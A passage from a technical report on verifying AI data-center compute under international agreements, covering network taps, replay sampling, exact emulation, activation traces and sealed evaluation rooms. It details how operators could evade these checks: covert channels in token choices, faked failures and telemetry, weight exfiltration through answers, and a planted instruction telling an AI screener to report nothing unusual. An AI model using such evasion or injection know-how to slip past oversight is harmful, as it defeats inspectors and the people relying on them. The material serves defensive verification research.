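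Actual storage needs should be far smaller, because nearly all of those 200 bytes are packaging. Storing only the tokens, at 4 bytes each, would reduce the same year's output to about 25 petabytes. The operator would then have to rebuild the packaging exactly whenever the inspector asked for the data behind a hash, since one wrong byte changes the hash. Putting ten tokens in each message would cut the full record to roughly an eighth of its size and prevent the guessing attack.

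Keeping the plaintext creates problems besides the cost of storage. Some AI services promise their customers to delete prompts immediately, and laws vary on how long a company may keep such data. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* also identifies a conflict with confidential computing, the hardware mode that attestation of model weights relies on. If a site uses ordinary encryption for its internal traffic, the operator can save the keys and decrypt the record later. Confidential computing hides the keys from the operator, who then could not produce the plaintext. An operator might therefore have to choose between recording traffic and attesting model weights, or leave the traffic on the tapped cables unencrypted.

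### Work that stays inside the site

A tap at the site boundary records what leaves, not what the accelerators computed. Cankaya and colleagues designed their device for services with outside customers. If the operator uses a stolen model to write training examples for another model in the same building, the examples never cross the boundary and the tap does not record them. The tap also misses the work of a stolen model that runs experiments or improves software on the site's own servers. Some result presumably has to leave eventually, but it could be a small file that gives little sign of how much computation went into it.

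The operator also needs less hidden traffic than the amount of computation suggests. In the hypothetical case, the stolen model produces 400,000 tokens a second. An operator that wanted to sell all of that output would need a hidden channel of about 6.4 to 12.8 megabits a second, with each token encoded in 2 to 4 bytes. One that used the model to find security holes in other people's software might need to send out only the findings.

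In a note on taps, Cankaya guesses that a well-constrained boundary would still leak about 100 bits a second, but stresses that nobody has tested this figure. That would be about one megabyte a day, enough for 270 reports of 1,000 tokens each. The operator would have to discard more than 99.99% of the stolen model's output, but might only want the reports.

Some of this leakage comes from events that the warden can't control. The operator could cut an answer short, blame a hardware failure, and encode a message in the point where the answer stops. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs has about 96 genuine failures a day. If an answer can break off at any of 8,000 points, each failure carries up to 13 bits, for a total of about one kilobit a day. Faking more failures would leak more, but the higher failure rate would look suspicious.

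The operator could also hide messages in the last digits of diagnostic data, such as chip temperatures and fan speeds, because inspectors can't recompute the exact values. The rules would have to limit how much of this data leaves the site or require the operator to round it. The operator could hide much more information in the model's answers, and preventing that depends on how precisely inspectors can re-run the work.

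Incoming traffic is even harder to control. The device hashes it too, but customers can send almost anything, and Cankaya and colleagues give no upper limit on how much an operator could hide in customers' prompts and files. An accomplice posing as a customer could upload instructions for the hidden work, or the stolen weights in pieces. A terabyte of disguised uploads would look strange at a service that mostly answers short questions, but much less strange at one that processes video.

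### Taps on internal links

More taps inside the data center could reveal some of the work that never leaves it, but the volume of internal traffic makes this difficult. Cankaya considers a standard group of 256 H100 GPUs. When the group serves a model at full speed, it exchanges less than one gigabit a second with the outside world, including the packaging around each token. Its links to other groups have a combined capacity of about 205,000 gigabits a second. Nobody could store that much traffic, so inspectors would have to sample it.

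Every link would have a passive splitter, and an optical switch would connect one randomly chosen link at a time to a device that records a short stretch of traffic. The recording would contain intermediate results of the computation, which are distinctive enough for inspectors to compare with a re-run of the declared work. Because the operator couldn't predict which link would be recorded, it would risk exposure whenever hidden work used any of them.

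Cankaya's cost estimates, as shares of the total cost of the data center, cover equipment but not the physical security around it.

| Where the tap is | What it can record | Estimated cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site boundary | Prompts, answers, remote logins and file transfers | Under 0.01% | Work whose results stay inside |
| Links to storage | Weights and data that the servers load or save | 0.3–0.5% | Extra use of a model that the servers have already loaded |
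| Optical links between accelerators | Random samples of intermediate results | 0.2–1.5% | Models that fit within an untapped group |
| Copper links within a rack | Samples of the same kind | No estimate | Needs the manufacturer's help |

The links to storage look like the best place to start looking for an unregistered model. Cankaya thinks taps could hash all of the traffic on these links rather than a sample. If the operator loads stolen weights from the site's storage system, the file crosses the links, and the operator later has to produce plaintext that matches the hashes. The taps would miss weights that the operator had stored on a drive inside the server before inspectors installed the taps, so inspectors would have to wipe or search the machines first.

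The copper links are the most serious gap. Light splitters don't work on copper, and newer systems use copper to join many accelerators into one unit. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs this way and has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory, more than enough to hold a terabyte of stolen weights, so a stolen model could run within one rack without sending anything over the optical links between racks. The 200 accelerators in the hypothetical case would fill fewer than three such racks. To tap the copper, the manufacturer would have to modify its switch chips or add signal-boosting chips with a monitoring output. Cankaya expects this to take at least a year before production could start.

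Equipment supply would limit a worldwide rollout. Cankaya estimates that the world has roughly 15 million H100-equivalent accelerators. Each group of 256 GPUs would need an optical switch, so covering them all would take about 58,600 switches. Manufacturers shipped around 10,000 in 2023. Cankaya therefore recommends starting with boundary taps, then adding storage taps within about a year and the other taps over several years.

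*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* examines the simpler measure of capping the speed of the links between groups of chips instead of recording their traffic. In the paper's experiments, such limits separated training from inference. A cap could help enforce a ban on training, but it would do little to identify which model is running.

### No other way out

Boundary taps work only if they cover every way in and out of the site. An employee could carry in a stolen model on a pocket-sized terabyte drive, and a hidden radio link or an extra fiber could send out its answers. Cankaya and colleagues assume that somebody prevents this and leave the methods to others. The problem resembles guarding against insiders, except that the insider is the whole company, which owns the building and employs the staff.

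Cankaya's overview proposes continuous monitoring of who enters and leaves, which devices they touch, the cabling of the taps, and the site perimeter. Sensors would monitor the servers for unusual radio or sound signals and send the inspector only an alarm. Inspectors would also examine randomly chosen splitters and other optical parts.

Computers can also transmit data without any extra equipment. Researchers have made isolated computers do this through fan sounds, blinking lights and radio noise from their memory. Cankaya's note on taps puts the radio method, one of the fastest demonstrated, at about 1,000 bits a second from three meters away in the lab, and about 100 from seven meters. At the higher rate, a prompt and answer of a few tens of kilobytes would take minutes to send. A data center needs no wireless links of its own, so deliberate radio noise inside the building could drown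 out most such signals.

Power cables are harder to deal with, since every site needs them. Servers could send a signal out of the building through the power supply, and the filters that block such signals to military standards are made in small volumes, mostly by hand. Cankaya thinks reducing all these leaks to less than a kilobit a second is much more achievable than eliminating them. That limit should prevent bulk use of a stolen model, but it would not stop an operator who wants a few short reports a day, since even 100 bits a second could carry hundreds a day.

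### What engineers have built

Cankaya and colleagues had not built the Secure Gateway Device when they published the design in April 2026. Their Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 8,000 times slower than the traffic rate in their storage estimate. They argue that building faster hardware is an engineering task, because most of the parts are already in use elsewhere. For example, Germany's main stock exchange records trading traffic with 60 programmable tap devices. Researchers have also built active wardens that handle 100 gigabits a second, but these serve a single owner. According to Cankaya's overview, nobody has yet built a warden with its logic fixed in a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can wire for one task after manufacture. Cankaya prefers this form because it leaves no software to attack.

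Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, later tested the hashing step on real equipment. In *Network Traffic Hashing*, a server with a 32-core processor received traffic from another machine over a 400-gigabit link. The fastest algorithms ran at nearly the full speed of the link with packets of 1,500 bytes, a common size on ordinary networks, but none did with packets of 512 bytes or less. Amodo also tried a network processor with built-in encryption hardware, but it reached only about 162 gigabits a second because every packet had to pass through its memory twice.

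If a service sends each token in its own 200-byte message, as the storage estimate assumes, the gateway would handle packets in the size range where the server couldn't keep up. Sending ten tokens at a time would cut the rate from 200 million packets a second to 20 million, so the operator would have several reasons to agree to it.

The fastest hash algorithms in Amodo's test were keyed, meaning that only someone with a secret key can compute the hash. The operator needs the key to confirm that the inspector's device is sending only hashes, but with the key it might be able to find a false plaintext that matches a hash, because these algorithms weren't designed to resist someone who knows the key. BLAKE3, which needs no key, kept up only when packets were 9,000 bytes. Cankaya and colleagues would instead use the standard SHA-3 algorithm on an FPGA, and they calculate that about an eighth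 of a mid-range chip could handle 400 gigabits a second.

Amodo concludes that putting a server on every link would probably be unacceptable where inspectors have to cover more than 10,000 links, and that they will likely need FPGAs or custom chips instead. It had not yet built an FPGA prototype. The most important open question, in its view, is what the device should hash, because the same answer may be split into packets of different sizes each time it is sent. Without a fixed rule that both sides follow, an honest operator could fail a check.

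Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot under construction that combines network taps with re-running work on a rack of Nvidia H200 accelerators. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a separate testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes both the failures and the successes. The documentation of *Fides*, an open-source test program for packet hashing, cites a status report in which Amodo graded 17 pieces of engineering needed for a system of taps and re-running. Amodo rated most of them as not started or not on track.

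## Re-running a random sample of the recorded work

Hashes from the taps let inspectors detect changes to the operator's records, but they don't show whether the recorded answers came from the registered model. To test that, inspectors replay recorded requests on the registered weights with the recorded settings and check whether the answers match the recorded ones.

1. The inspector picks one of the taps' hashes at random.
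2. The operator produces the matching plaintext and everything else that shaped the answer: the system prompt, the temperature (how much randomness the software allows in choosing tokens) and the seed (the number that starts the random-number generator).
3. The replay machine checks that the plaintext gives the recorded hash and that the weights it has loaded have a hash on the register.
4. It feeds the prompt and the recorded answer through the model and works out which token the registered model would have chosen at each position.
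5. It compares these tokens with the recorded ones and releases a verdict.

The seed matters because language models usually choose tokens partly at random. Two honest runs of the same prompt with different seeds would give different answers, but using the same seed produces the same random numbers.

Checking an answer takes less computing than writing it, because a model writes one token at a time but can process every position of an existing answer at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the speedup at three to five times. The replay would have to run where inspectors can't copy the prompts or weights, unless the operator could supply a zero-knowledge proof (a cryptographic proof that doesn't reveal the inputs but shows the computation was done correctly).

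### How many requests to replay

Let $p$ be the share of the recorded work that came from the wrong model, and suppose for now that a replay always recognises such work. Each random pick is genuine with probability $1-p$, so $n$ picks are all genuine with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of finding at least one false record is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

In the hypothetical data center, $p = 0.02$ if the operator passes off the stolen model's output as the chatbot's. With 150 samples, $0.98^{150}$ is about 0.048, so inspectors have about a 95% chance of catching the substitution.

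The formula doesn't include the size of the site. Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* uses an average answer length of 600 tokens, based on usage data from the model marketplace OpenRouter. At that length, the hypothetical site produces about 2.9 billion answers a day, of which 58 million are false. Inspectors would need the same 150 samples if it produced a thousand times as many answers with the same share false, just as a poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one.

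| Share of recorded work from the wrong model | Equivalent accelerators, out of 10,000 | Samples for a 95% chance | Samples for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 29 | 44 |
| 2% | 200 | 149 | 228 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A small share of a large site can still be a lot of hardware. If the operator diverted the same 200 accelerators at a site with 100,000, the share would be 0.2% and inspectors would need about 1,500 samples for a 95% chance of detection. Brief substitutions are also harder to detect. If inspectors draw 150 samples a month and the operator substitutes 2% of its work on a single day, the share for the month is under 0.07% and the chance of detection is below 10%. Drawing 150 samples every day raises it to 95%.

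The operator could also pack the hidden work into a few very long answers, so that 2% of the tokens belong to only 0.1% of the requests. Inspectors who picked requests with equal probability would then need 3,000 samples instead of 150. They should pick tokens at random and replay the answer containing each one. Picking the taps' hashes at random comes close to this if every hash covers the same number of packets and the packets carry similar numbers of tokens.

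Deterrence might take far fewer samples. If a 5% chance of detection is enough to deter the operator, three samples would do, since they give a chance of almost 6%. But if the replay recognises only half of the false records, the effective share of false records is halved, and inspectors would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of detection.

Re-running samples can't detect hidden work that is missing from the record, as it is with time-slicing. Then $p$ is zero, and the formula gives a detection probability of zero for any number of samples.

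### Why an honest replay can differ

Even an honest operator's records won't always match a replay exactly, because of rounding. Computers store the numbers in a model with a limited number of digits and round the result of each addition. In an example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, a computer that keeps three digits adds 1230 and 23.4 and stores 1250 instead of 1253.4.

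Because computers round, the order of additions can change the total. A computer that keeps three significant digits gets 1230 for 1230 + 4 + 4 if it works from left to right, because it rounds 1234 down each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1238 and rounds that up to 1240. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

A pass through a large model involves an enormous number of additions, which software divides among the accelerator's many cores. The division depends on the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together), which changes with customer demand. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) also identifies batch size as the largest source of differences.

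Thinking Machines found that the usual operations in inference add numbers in an order that doesn't depend on the unpredictable timing of the cores, which many researchers had blamed for differences between runs. If a server processes exactly the same batch again, it gets exactly the same result.

Whether a re-run matches the original also depends on the chip and its software. In the experiments in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Nvidia's H100 and H200 gave identical results because their matrix-multiplication circuits share a design, but the older A100 gave different ones. Moving from one major version of Nvidia's software to the next changed a model's internal values by 1–5%.

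Most rounding differences have no visible effect. The model scores every possible next token, and rounding can change the choice only when two tokens are almost tied. But each token depends on the text before it, so one changed token can change the rest of the answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with the random choice of tokens switched off, produced 80 different answers.

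Replay limits this problem by feeding the recorded answer back through the model. The model predicts each token from the recorded text before it, so a near-tie causes one mismatch and doesn't affect the rest of the comparison.

Engineers can also remove the batch effect by making the software add numbers in the same order at every batch size. Thinking Machines wrote such software, and LMSYS built on it for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Cankaya estimates that the Thinking Machines version reduces throughput by about 20%, though the Chinese developer DeepSeek claims that its own version adds very little overhead. Inspectors can't assume that every operator will adopt such software, so researchers have developed ways of checking ordinary systems.

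### Testing whether a mismatch is plausible

Karvonen and colleagues measure how close each recorded token came to being the registered model's choice. Many serving programs add random noise, generated from the seed, to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total. The replay repeats the procedure with the same seed. If $\ell_i$ is the replay's score for token $i$, $g_i$ is the noise and $T$ is the temperature, the recorded token $t$ falls short of the replay's choice by

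$$\delta = \max_i(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_t + T g_t)$$

The gap $\delta$ is zero if the replay chooses the recorded token. Suppose the replay's highest total is 9.42, for "large", but the record contains "big". Rounding probably explains the mismatch if the total for "big" is 9.41, but almost certainly doesn't if it is 5.80. The test caps extreme gaps, averages all the gaps over many tokens, and compares the average with the range found in honest runs.

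The experiments used three open models, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, and about a million tokens for each of nine setups. Some setups were honest variations, such as a different chip or a model split across four chips, and others contained a deliberate fault. In honest runs, the recorded token matched the one chosen in the replay more than 98% of the time.

The most relevant fault for inspectors is replacing the declared model with a copy quantized to 4 bits. The test distinguished this copy from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, even when Karvonen and colleagues allowed at most 1% of honest batches to fail, so one answer of average length would usually be enough. A quantized copy is hard to detect because it's the same model with less precise numbers. A separately trained stolen model should differ on many more tokens, although the main experiments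 didn't include one.

Smaller changes take more text to detect. When the model's short-term working memory (its KV cache) was stored with 8 bits per number, the test typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, or roughly two to nine average answers. Inspectors could pool several answers if all of them had the same fault. But if only one answer in fifty is false, pooling random answers would dilute the evidence. Inspectors would have to follow up a suspicious answer by requesting others from the same server and hour.

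Mixed hardware also weakens the test. With the 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest runs on A100s and H200s differed so much that the standard test missed a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. It still detected the 4-bit copy, but only after a few thousand tokens. Runs with a different serving program varied so widely that Karvonen and colleagues left them out of the main honest baseline. Each setup that inspectors accept as honest widens the range of accepted results, which makes dishonest setups harder to detect. When the replay used the same chip type, layout and software as the original run, even the smallest faults were detectable within a few thousand tokens.

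A false-alarm rate of 1% is too high for inspections. If inspectors tested 150 answers a day, an honest site would fail an average of 1.5. The hypothetical cheating site would fail about 4.5, and on many days inspectors couldn't tell the two apart. At a rate of 0.01%, an honest site would fail about one answer every two months, while the cheating site would still fail three a day. Inspectors would therefore need a strict threshold, which requires longer answers or matching hardware. They would also need a second test before accusing anyone.

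Some failures would come from honest mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. It sometimes kept the model from choosing its most likely next token, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts. A service with this bug might fail inspectors' replays even if no one cheated. Operators have a commercial reason to install the tests, because they could use them to find such bugs.

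### What the tolerance lets through

Any allowance for rounding also gives a dishonest operator some freedom to choose tokens, which it can use to send hidden information out of the site. The taps can't stop this because the hidden message is part of an ordinary answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) calculates how much information could get out this way.

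An intruder who has taken over a company's inference server could try to send out the model's weights inside its answers. To detect this, the company can log every prompt, answer and seed. A separate machine then replays a random selection and flags tokens that the model was unlikely to choose with the recorded seed.

Counting the answers that can pass gives a limit on the leak. If the threshold allows $\tau$ bits of freedom per token, at most $2^{\ell\tau}$ different answers of $\ell$ tokens can pass, so an intruder can convey at most $\ell\tau$ bits by choosing one of them. The limit holds however the intruder encodes the message, but it assumes that the logs are complete and that the intruder can't predict which answers the company will check. Under an international agreement, the logs would have to come from the taps, because the company itself would be the opponent.

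For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Rinberg and colleagues report that the check cuts the information an intruder could send to less than 0.5% of the maximum. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days if it would otherwise take one. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below $10^{-2}$ (one in 100) for this result, but its list of contributions gives $10^{-2}\%$ (one in 10,000). If the rate applies to single tokens, an honest answer of 600 tokens would contain about six flagged tokens at the higher rate. At the lower rate, only about one such answer in 17 would contain any.

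Half a percent can still be a lot of data. Choosing freely among 200,000 tokens conveys about 17.6 bits, and 0.5% of that is about 0.09 bits per token. Rounding up to 0.1 bits, a site with 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak

$$200{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 0.1 = 40\ \text{megabits per second}$$

This is the most that could pass the check, and an operator would probably achieve less. The maximum is still about 430 gigabytes a day, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under two and a half days. It is 40,000 times the limit of one kilobit a second that Cankaya hopes to achieve for leaks through radio noise, power cables and similar routes. The hypothetical site with 10,000 accelerators could leak up to 2 megabits a second, enough to carry between a sixth and a third of the stolen model's output.

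Replaying more answers would not shrink this leak, since an answer that stays within the tolerance passes every time. Inspectors have to reduce the tolerance. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes a target of keeping the hidden channel below 0.01% of capacity, as one way for checks on inference to slow covert training. If the two percentages measure the same thing, the target is fifty times stricter than the result for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The essay's author knew of no prototype that met it.

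### Reproducing every rounding error

Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* aims to remove the tolerance altogether. Since a chip gives the same result for the same batch under the same conditions, inspectors can reproduce the operator's rounding if they know those conditions. They need a record of five things:

- the chip model;
- the exact weights, in the quantized form that the operator used;
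- how the operator divided the model among chips, both for reading prompts and for writing answers;
- the versions of all the software, including any custom code;
- the batch size at every pass through the model.

The first four rarely change while a service is running. The batch size changes constantly, but if the chips process prompts and generate answers in separate passes, the operator only has to record one whole number per pass. If they mix the two, the operator also has to log the length and type of each request in the batch. The operator has to record the seed and temperature too, which aren't on this list because it covers only the arithmetic.

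Cankaya tested unmodified versions of two common programs for running AI models. With the conditions fixed, repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit, even on separate cards of the same type. The number of other requests in a batch could alter a result, but their content never did.

The exception involved some models that store their weights as integers. Before using such weights, the chip converts them with a small program called a kernel. One of these kernels lets the chip's cores add their partial results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. That order depends on temperature, memory traffic and other conditions that nobody can record, so two identical runs gave different results. The same model gave identical results when Cankaya switched to another kernel. An agreement could forbid unpredictable kernels. Cankaya writes that they have become rare in modern inference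 software, but one large model in the tests, Kimi-K2-Thinking, still used one.

Inspectors don't need the operator's type of chip either. Cankaya built an emulator, a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates each rounding step of an Nvidia GPU. It adds numbers in the same order as the GPU's circuits and uses tables of the chip's slightly inaccurate answers for functions such as exponentials. On the A100, L40, L40S and H100, the emulator matched every intermediate value in one of the two main types of block in a language model. It also matched all 71 million values that Cankaya compared in the other, more complicated type, though the published comparison for that type covers only the A100.

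These tests used a model with 4 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model. Many large models are also mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights. Cankaya found that such models gave identical results on repeated runs, but the emulator does not yet cover them. The emulator also failed on 100-token prompts on the H100, where Nvidia's library sometimes switches to a proprietary kernel. At 250 tokens and above, the results matched, even with confidential computing turned on. Using the emulator on Huawei's accelerators would first require measuring their rounding in the same detail.

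Emulation is slow, but sampling keeps the amount of computation manageable. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and requests of 6,000 tokens, Cankaya calculates that 3,200 replays a day would occupy about three high-end server processors. Imitating the order of additions would require at least ten times as many, or around 30. A sample of 3,200 would give a 96% chance of catching an operator that falsified 0.1% of its records. Much longer requests and ten times as many samples would raise the total to several thousand processors, which is still small compared with a site that has 100,000 accelerators.

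With exact replay, the comparison is pass or fail. Rounding can no longer explain a different token, so the operator loses the 0.1 bits of freedom. The operator could also save a hash of a single set of numbers from the model's last layer, so that the check covers internal values as well as the text. Almost any difference earlier in the computation would change that hash, so it would reveal even a quantized copy that chose the same tokens.

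Rounding can also reveal undeclared requests. If an operator declares a batch of 32 requests but processes 33, the chip may add the numbers in a different order and leave a trace in the declared answers. The extra request would go through the same weights as the others, so this mainly catches hidden use of the registered model, not a second model. It can also miss extra requests, because some neighbouring batch sizes produce identical results. Software that keeps results the same at any batch size would remove the evidence, so Cankaya suggests that an agreement might have to prohibit it.

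### Committing to traces of the model's internal activity

A variant that takes less computation uses the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. The operator saves a compressed trace of them while serving the customer and commits to it before learning which requests inspectors will check. Activations give much more evidence per token than the text does, because two models' activations differ even when the models choose the same word.

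One early scheme, *TOPLOC*, stores 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens, about a thousandth of the space the uncompressed values would take. In its own tests, it detected every unauthorized change of model, prompt or numerical precision. But Karvonen and colleagues found that, with its single fixed threshold, it missed small deviations such as quantization.

Their alternative, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the thousands of activations at each position by a random matrix that both sides know, leaving only a few numbers. Inspectors re-run the text, compress their own activations in the same way and measure the distance between the two results. This caught a 4-bit copy with as few as two tokens, while the test on text alone needed up to 300. In the hardest case, with the 8-bit working memory and different chips on each side, the trace took 7.25 bytes per token, which would come to about 12.5 terabytes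 a day at the hypothetical site.

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) describes a check that doesn't re-run the text. The operator passes the model's activations through a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that converts them into a list of features, few of which are active at once. The operator saves the 32 strongest features at each position and publishes the root of a hash tree over them. Inspectors then open a few random positions and compare the features with a public library of 96 reference prompts.

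All 17 substitutes that Liu tried failed this check, including small models fine-tuned to imitate the declared model's features. When the server handled 32 requests at once, making the trace added at most 2.1% to the running time. The largest declared model tested had only 9 billion parameters, though. None of the 112 honest runs failed, but that is too few runs to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 2.6%.

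The more serious weakness, which all of these schemes share, is that a matching trace shows that the registered model processed the recorded text, but not that it wrote the text. An operator could let the stolen model write an answer, run that answer through the registered model and store the activations. Liu found that cheating this way would take only about 3% less time than honest service, and Karvonen and colleagues likewise argue that a cheating provider would end up doing the work it wanted to avoid.

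That reasoning applies to a company that secretly serves a cheaper model to save money. An operator with a stolen model wants that model's answers and may accept the extra computation. A model also reads a finished answer several times faster than it writes one, so the extra computation might be modest. Traces alone would therefore be a poor check on unauthorized weights.

The test on tokens and seeds closes this gap, because a stolen model's answer would contain many tokens that the registered model would not have chosen with the recorded seed. To pass, the operator would have to generate the recorded answers with the registered model, which would use up the capacity it wanted to divert.

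## Checking the sample without exposing the operator's secrets

A replay needs the exact weights and the customers' text, and the operator will not hand either to inspectors from a rival government. The inspectors can't leave the replay to the operator, because a cheating operator would report a match. Cankaya's system overview proposes running the replay in a sealed room inside the data center, on computers from each side that check one another. If zero-knowledge proofs come to need little enough computation, they could replace the room, because the operator could do the checking on its own machines without the inspectors having to trust those machines.

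### The sealed evaluation room

The room contains at least three small computer clusters, which might fit in three server racks. The operator trusts one, the inspector trusts another and a third party trusts the last. The clusters come from separate supply chains, run different software and have no connection to any outside network.

When the inspector picks a hash, the operator sends the plaintext, manifest entries and replay settings, and splitters on the incoming fiber copy them to all three clusters. Each cluster reassembles the packets, runs the replay and reaches a verdict. A result leaves the room only if all three verdicts agree. If the sample passes, the result contains only the hash the inspector sent. If it fails, the result can include the hashes of the suspicious data, but the data itself stays in the room.

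Each side relies on its own cluster for protection. If the operator rigged its cluster to pass everything, no false pass would leave the room, because the inspector's cluster would return a different verdict. If the inspector's cluster put part of the weights into its verdict, that verdict would differ from the other two and would not leave the room. Any mismatch triggers an investigation.

A single flaw common to all three clusters could defeat the scheme, so they should share as little hardware and code as possible. However, more varied clusters are also more likely to disagree even when they all work correctly, because different chips round differently. A pass-or-fail verdict hides most of these differences, but an answer near the edge of the tolerance could pass on one cluster and fail on another. Exact replay would avoid this if every cluster could reproduce the rounding of the operator's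 chips.

The inspector's challenges enter through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. The sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser. The operator can put splitters on both sides of the diode to check that no light travels backwards. When results leave, the operator's equipment re-sends each one on its own schedule, and a splitter gives the inspector a copy to compare with the original, as with the hashes from the taps.

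Leaks matter more in this room than in the server halls, because here the inspector's own programmable machines handle the weights and the customers' data. Cankaya thinks even a few leaked bits could be consequential. For example, the inspector's cluster could signal by deliberately giving a wrong verdict, so that no result comes out. Cankaya counts each such fault as one leaked bit and wants the two sides to agree on a maximum fault rate.

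The inspector's cluster can also convey information by choosing which sample to spoil. If the clusters check 150 samples a day and the agreement allows one fault a week, the inspector's cluster can spoil any one of that week's 1,050 samples, which conveys about 10 bits. Over a year this adds up to roughly 520 bits, enough for two 256-bit encryption keys.

A limit on faults also constrains the operator. In the hypothetical data center, where 2% of the records are false, about three of the 150 daily samples would fail. The operator's cluster could disagree each time to hide those failures, but that would cause about three faults a day.

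Cankaya has not settled how many rooms there should be. If every data center had its own room, confidential data would never leave the site, but each room would be another place that might leak. A few shared rooms would be easier to guard, but operators would have to send them confidential data. It is also unclear how to install and power the equipment and load programs onto it without opening a new path for leaks.

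### A fast machine that nobody has to trust

Replaying a large model takes powerful hardware with complicated software, which is hard to secure even for the party that owns it. Cankaya therefore splits each cluster into two parts. A small, simple device called the instructor holds the recorded result and compares it with the replayed one. Ordinary AI accelerators, called the executor, do the heavy arithmetic.

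The instructor gives the executor the inputs but not the expected result. Even if the operator had hacked the executor, the executor would have no result to copy and could pass only by doing the computation correctly.

This makes the fastest kind of replay harder to use, because that replay feeds the recorded answer back through the model, and a hacked executor could return the recorded tokens as its own predictions. In Cankaya's example, the instructor hands over the tokens but withholds the recorded activations and uses those for the comparison.

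As with the activation traces, a match doesn't prove that the registered model generated the text. To check that, the instructor could send only the prompt, seed and other settings and have the executor generate the answer from scratch. This would take several times as much computation and require exact replay.

There are some engineering precedents for guarding a complex machine with a simple one. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, a research design in which a small "sentry" repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic before any output can leave. The prototype sentry took only 3,543 lines of hardware code. Aircraft, railways and spacecraft also use redundant computers whose outputs are compared, though usually to catch faults rather than attacks.

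### Information barriers in nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they check a warhead. Its radiation can help show that it is genuine, but a detailed measurement could reveal secrets of its design. Arms-control researchers developed information barriers, devices that take the full measurement but show inspectors only a yes or a no.

Cankaya describes two examples. CIVET analyses detector data with software that both sides developed together, running on simple hardware that both can examine. TRIS uses custom hardware that performs a single logical operation on a compressed radiation spectrum.

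Both devices do one small, fixed job. According to Cankaya, researchers tried for three decades to build electronic systems that both sides could trust and failed at anything beyond extremely minimal chips. A review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. Replaying a language model is far more complex than comparing two radiation spectra, so a single computer that both sides trust is probably not feasible.

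The evaluation room avoids the need for one. Both sides need to trust only the parts that control where data can go, such as splitters, diodes and enclosures, and they can inspect these because they contain no logic. The nuclear precedent therefore supports the yes-or-no answer more than it supports the room, which is still only a design. Each side also needs a computer that it can trust on its own. That may be hard for the third party, since few countries can make processors without foreign suppliers.

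### Screening the opened records automatically

Checking for unauthorized weights requires no judgement, because it only involves confirming that the weights have a hash on the register and that the replay matches. But an agreement might also ban certain uses of registered models, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns, and detecting those uses requires interpreting the text. Cankaya expects inspections to screen millions of pieces of work a day, even with sparse sampling. That is too many for people to read, and the readers would see private data, so software would have to do it.

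Hausenloy and Li built an early example, an inspector that uses Anthropic's Claude model. It reads a record of what a machine did and returns a verdict, a confidence level and the evidence behind them. In their demonstration, it used measurements such as power, memory use and temperature to judge whether a machine was training or serving a model and how large the model was.

*Agentic Witnessing*, another design that Cankaya discusses, has a language model read private files and answer only true, false, unsure or error. Each answer reveals at most two bits. But inspectors who could ask unlimited questions about a file could reconstruct it, so the two sides would have to agree on the questions beforehand.

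The operator could try to fool the screening software by planting instructions in the text, such as a line telling the inspecting model to report nothing unusual. The software could also flag honest records by mistake. If it did this for one record in a thousand, a million honest records a day would produce 1,000 false alarms.

As long as the operator has to keep the plaintext, inspectors can screen the same records again later with better software, which might catch a trick that worked the first time.

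### How a zero-knowledge proof would replace the room

With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator does the computation on its own hardware and sends the inspector a file showing that the result is correct. The proof establishes that the operator knows a secret $w$ for which

$$C(x, w) = y$$

where $C$ is a public computation, $x$ is its public input and $y$ is its public output. Here $C$ is a pass through the model, and $w$ includes the weights and all the intermediate values. The inspector learns nothing about $w$ beyond what $x$ and $y$ already imply.

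Most existing systems serve a customer checking a provider, so the prompt and answer can be public. An inspector must not see either, so both would have to become part of $w$, and the tap's hash would replace them in the public part. The operator would then prove that it knows a prompt and an answer that give this hash, and that the registered weights produced the answer.

Computing the hash inside the proof might add little proving time. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, built a component that proves one 64-byte step of the BLAKE3 hash in 2.8 microseconds. At that rate, proving the hash of the 120 kilobytes of traffic for a 600-token answer would take about 5 milliseconds. This estimate excludes the time needed to commit to the data, which Solberg had not yet measured.

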